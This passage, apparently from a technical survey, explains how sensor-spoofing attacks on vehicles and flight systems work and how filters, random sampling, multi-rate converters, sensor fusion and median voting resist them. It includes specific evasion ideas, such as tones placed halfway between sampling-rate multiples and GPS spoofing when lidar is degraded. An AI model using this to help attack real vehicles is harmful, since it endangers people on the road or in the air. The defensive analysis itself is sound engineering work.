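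For example, suppose a link loses at most one of any three consecutive bits. Sending each bit twice guarantees that it arrives, because two neighbouring bits can't both be lost, so C₀ is at least a half. Saberi and colleagues give an upper limit of two thirds. The link can therefore keep an error bounded if it grows by a factor below 1.41 between samples, but not if the factor is above 1.59.

Saberi, Farokhi and Nair (2020, *Bounded Estimation over Finite-State Channels*) extended the condition to links with more complicated error patterns. They noted that such models suit deliberate interference because they need no assumptions about its probabilities. But the models still require some limit on the error pattern, and C₀ is zero if a jammer can block every symbol. An engineer has to enforce the limit physically, for instance with a shielded cable.

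### Filters, random timing and several converters

An analogue filter ahead of the sampler is the only one of the common sampling defences that directly bounds the false signal. A simple filter with cutoff frequency f₀ multiplies a tone of frequency f by

1/√(1 + (f/f₀)²).

A filter with a 20 Hz cutoff, which covers most movement, makes a 4,500 Hz tone 225 times weaker. It also delays slow signals by about 8 milliseconds, during which a vehicle at 40 m/s travels 0.3 metres. The tone's original strength must still be limited, and the circuits ahead of the filter must not saturate, or the filter will pass on a false constant acceleration.

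Real filters also have flaws. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *ADC-Bank* that a filter with a very sharp cutoff keeps oscillating after a sudden change in its input and delays different frequencies by different amounts. They also cite evidence that unwanted electrical effects in small components can let through frequencies far above the cutoff.

Sampling at random times can stop an attacker's tone from aliasing into a constant error. A 4,500 Hz tone of amplitude A completes a cycle in 0.22 milliseconds. If the sensor shifts each reading by a random amount of up to one full cycle, the tone adds a random value between −A and A to each reading. Averaging 100 readings typically leaves an error of about 0.07A. A real 20 Hz movement changes by at most 3% of its size during the shift, so the defence barely distorts it. But any single reading can still be wrong by A, so the worst-case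 bound does not improve. The defence also works only if the attacker cannot predict the timing.

Another method takes two readings half a cycle apart, so the tone pushes them in opposite directions and averaging them cancels it. The cancellation is complete at only one frequency. For an accelerometer that resonates between 4,000 and 5,500 Hz, with the timing set for the middle of that range, a tone at the upper edge would keep about a quarter of its amplitude.

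Sampling at a second rate can expose a false signal, as it did when a 90 Hz sensor separated tones that a 100 Hz sensor confused. When sampled at 100 and 130 Hz, a 201 Hz tone appears at 1 and 59 Hz respectively, and the mismatch exposes it. But a 1,301 Hz tone appears at 1 Hz in both records, so a physical filter has to remove it.

But the filter has to start much lower than 1,301 Hz. A 115 Hz tone is 15 Hz above the 100 Hz sampling rate and 15 Hz below the 130 Hz rate, so it appears at 15 Hz in both records. Any tone halfway between a multiple of one rate and a multiple of the other appears at the same frequency in both, provided the frequency at which it appears is low enough for both converters to record. A simple filter with a 20 Hz cutoff weakens the 115 Hz tone only about sixfold.

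Zhang and colleagues built a detector in which several converters sample the same motion sensor at different rates and software compares the frequencies in their records. Unlike genuine motion, an injected tone peaks at a different frequency in each record. When they played a 4,485 Hz tone at an accelerometer, the peak appeared at 16 Hz in the record sampled at 250 Hz and at 106 Hz in the one sampled at 920 Hz. The detector distinguished injected tones from normal movement on all four sensor models they tested.

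One of their own tests shows the halfway problem. A 22,700 Hz tone played at a gyroscope appeared at 300 Hz in the records sampled at both 700 and 1,000 Hz, because it is halfway between 22,400 and 23,000 Hz. Only a third record, sampled at 280 Hz, exposed the aliasing by showing a peak at 20 Hz.

Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker can't exploit tones at a common multiple of the converters' sampling rates, because such a tone may lie outside the sensor's resonant range and clock drift would soon expose it. But a tone halfway between a multiple of one rate and a multiple of the other can lie inside the range. With converters at 250 and 920 Hz, a 4,550 Hz tone appears at 50 Hz in both, and the accelerometer they tested resonates between 4,000 and 5,500 Hz. The attacker would need to know the true rates precisely, since a converter running 0.2% slow would separate the two peaks by about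 9 Hz. An engineer can add a third converter, or reject anything above 20 Hz as too fast to be real movement.

### Feedback, several sensors and neural networks

Xiao and colleagues examined three features that many machines rely on and that might absorb the error when an attacker corrupts a sensor. They concluded that none of the three is a complete defence.

The first is feedback. A controller that continually corrects its own errors can withstand many brief disturbances, and flight controllers are unaffected by most false oscillations above 5 Hz. The controller can also predict roughly what its last command should have done, so a reading that differs sharply from the prediction can raise an alarm. But feedback also acts on errors that don't exist. A false motion reading makes a camera stabiliser shake the camera. The error grows over time when the sensor measures a rate of change, as a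 gyroscope does. A false turn of half a degree per second makes the calculated heading 30 degrees wrong after a minute.

Combining several sensors makes an attack harder, partly because different models of motion sensor usually resonate at different frequencies, but interference that travels along a shared power cable can reach them all. An attacker can also exploit the way software usually gives more weight to the sensors it considers more precise. For example, a car might combine a satellite position accurate to 1 metre with a lidar position accurate to 10 centimetres, weighting each by the inverse of its squared error. The satellite position gets about 1% of the weight, so an attacker who shifts it by 10 metres moves the result by only 10 centimetres. If fog reduces the lidar's accuracy to 5 metres, the satellite position gets 96% of the weight, and the same attack moves the result by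 9.6 metres. Xiao and colleagues cite a demonstration in which false satellite signals took control of a similar system when its other sensors were uncertain.

Taking the middle reading from three sensors bounds the error when an attacker controls at most one of them. If all three measure the same quantity and are normally accurate to within e, the middle reading is still accurate to within e, because a false reading can be the middle one only if it lies between the other two. The bound no longer holds if the attacker controls two sensors.

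Neural networks resist many crude attacks because their outputs depend on raw sensor data in complicated ways and they can tolerate limited corruption. An attacker can exploit that complexity by using the network itself to search for a signal that changes its output, even without knowing how it works inside. Some attacks need only a few false lidar points, placed where the detector will mistake them for an object.

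Xiao and colleagues also describe a cheaper form of redundancy, a dummy circuit beside the real sensor. The dummy picks up the same radio interference but doesn't respond to the quantity the sensor measures, so any signal in it must be false. They also suggest putting several transducers with different resonant frequencies inside one accelerometer, so that a single tone can't disturb them all.

### Detecting an attack and stopping

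If the error is bounded, a machine can keep operating with a safety margin that covers it. Detecting an attack only shows that a reading is unreliable, so the machine then needs another safe action. The converters running at different rates mainly detect attacks. The filter and the middle of three readings bound the error, as long as their assumptions hold.

Detection takes time, and the machine may act on false readings in the meantime. Distinguishing a 1 Hz peak from a steady reading takes about a second of data. In the braking budget, a one-second delay at 40 m/s would add 40 metres to a margin of 6.55 metres. A detector that compares two distances could respond within one reading, but an attacker can keep the false distance just below the alarm's threshold. If the alarm sounds at a difference of half a metre and the second sensor is not under attack, the undetected error can be up to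 half a metre plus the second sensor's own error, and the engineer has to include it in the budget. Some attacks, such as those that hide a machine's movement between samples, leave no trace that a detector could find.

An attacker can also exploit the alarm. Someone who can't make a car see a particular false obstacle may still be able to disturb its sensors enough to set off the alarm, which takes only an existential injection. If the car then brakes hard on a motorway with a lorry close behind, the attacker has still created a danger. A gradual slowdown with a warning to the driver is safer, provided the car still has enough reliable information to stay in its lane.

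Some machines cannot stop safely. An aircraft in flight must keep using some measurement of its speed and angle after the alarm sounds, so its designers still need a reading with a bounded error, such as the middle of three sensor readings when at most one is under attack.
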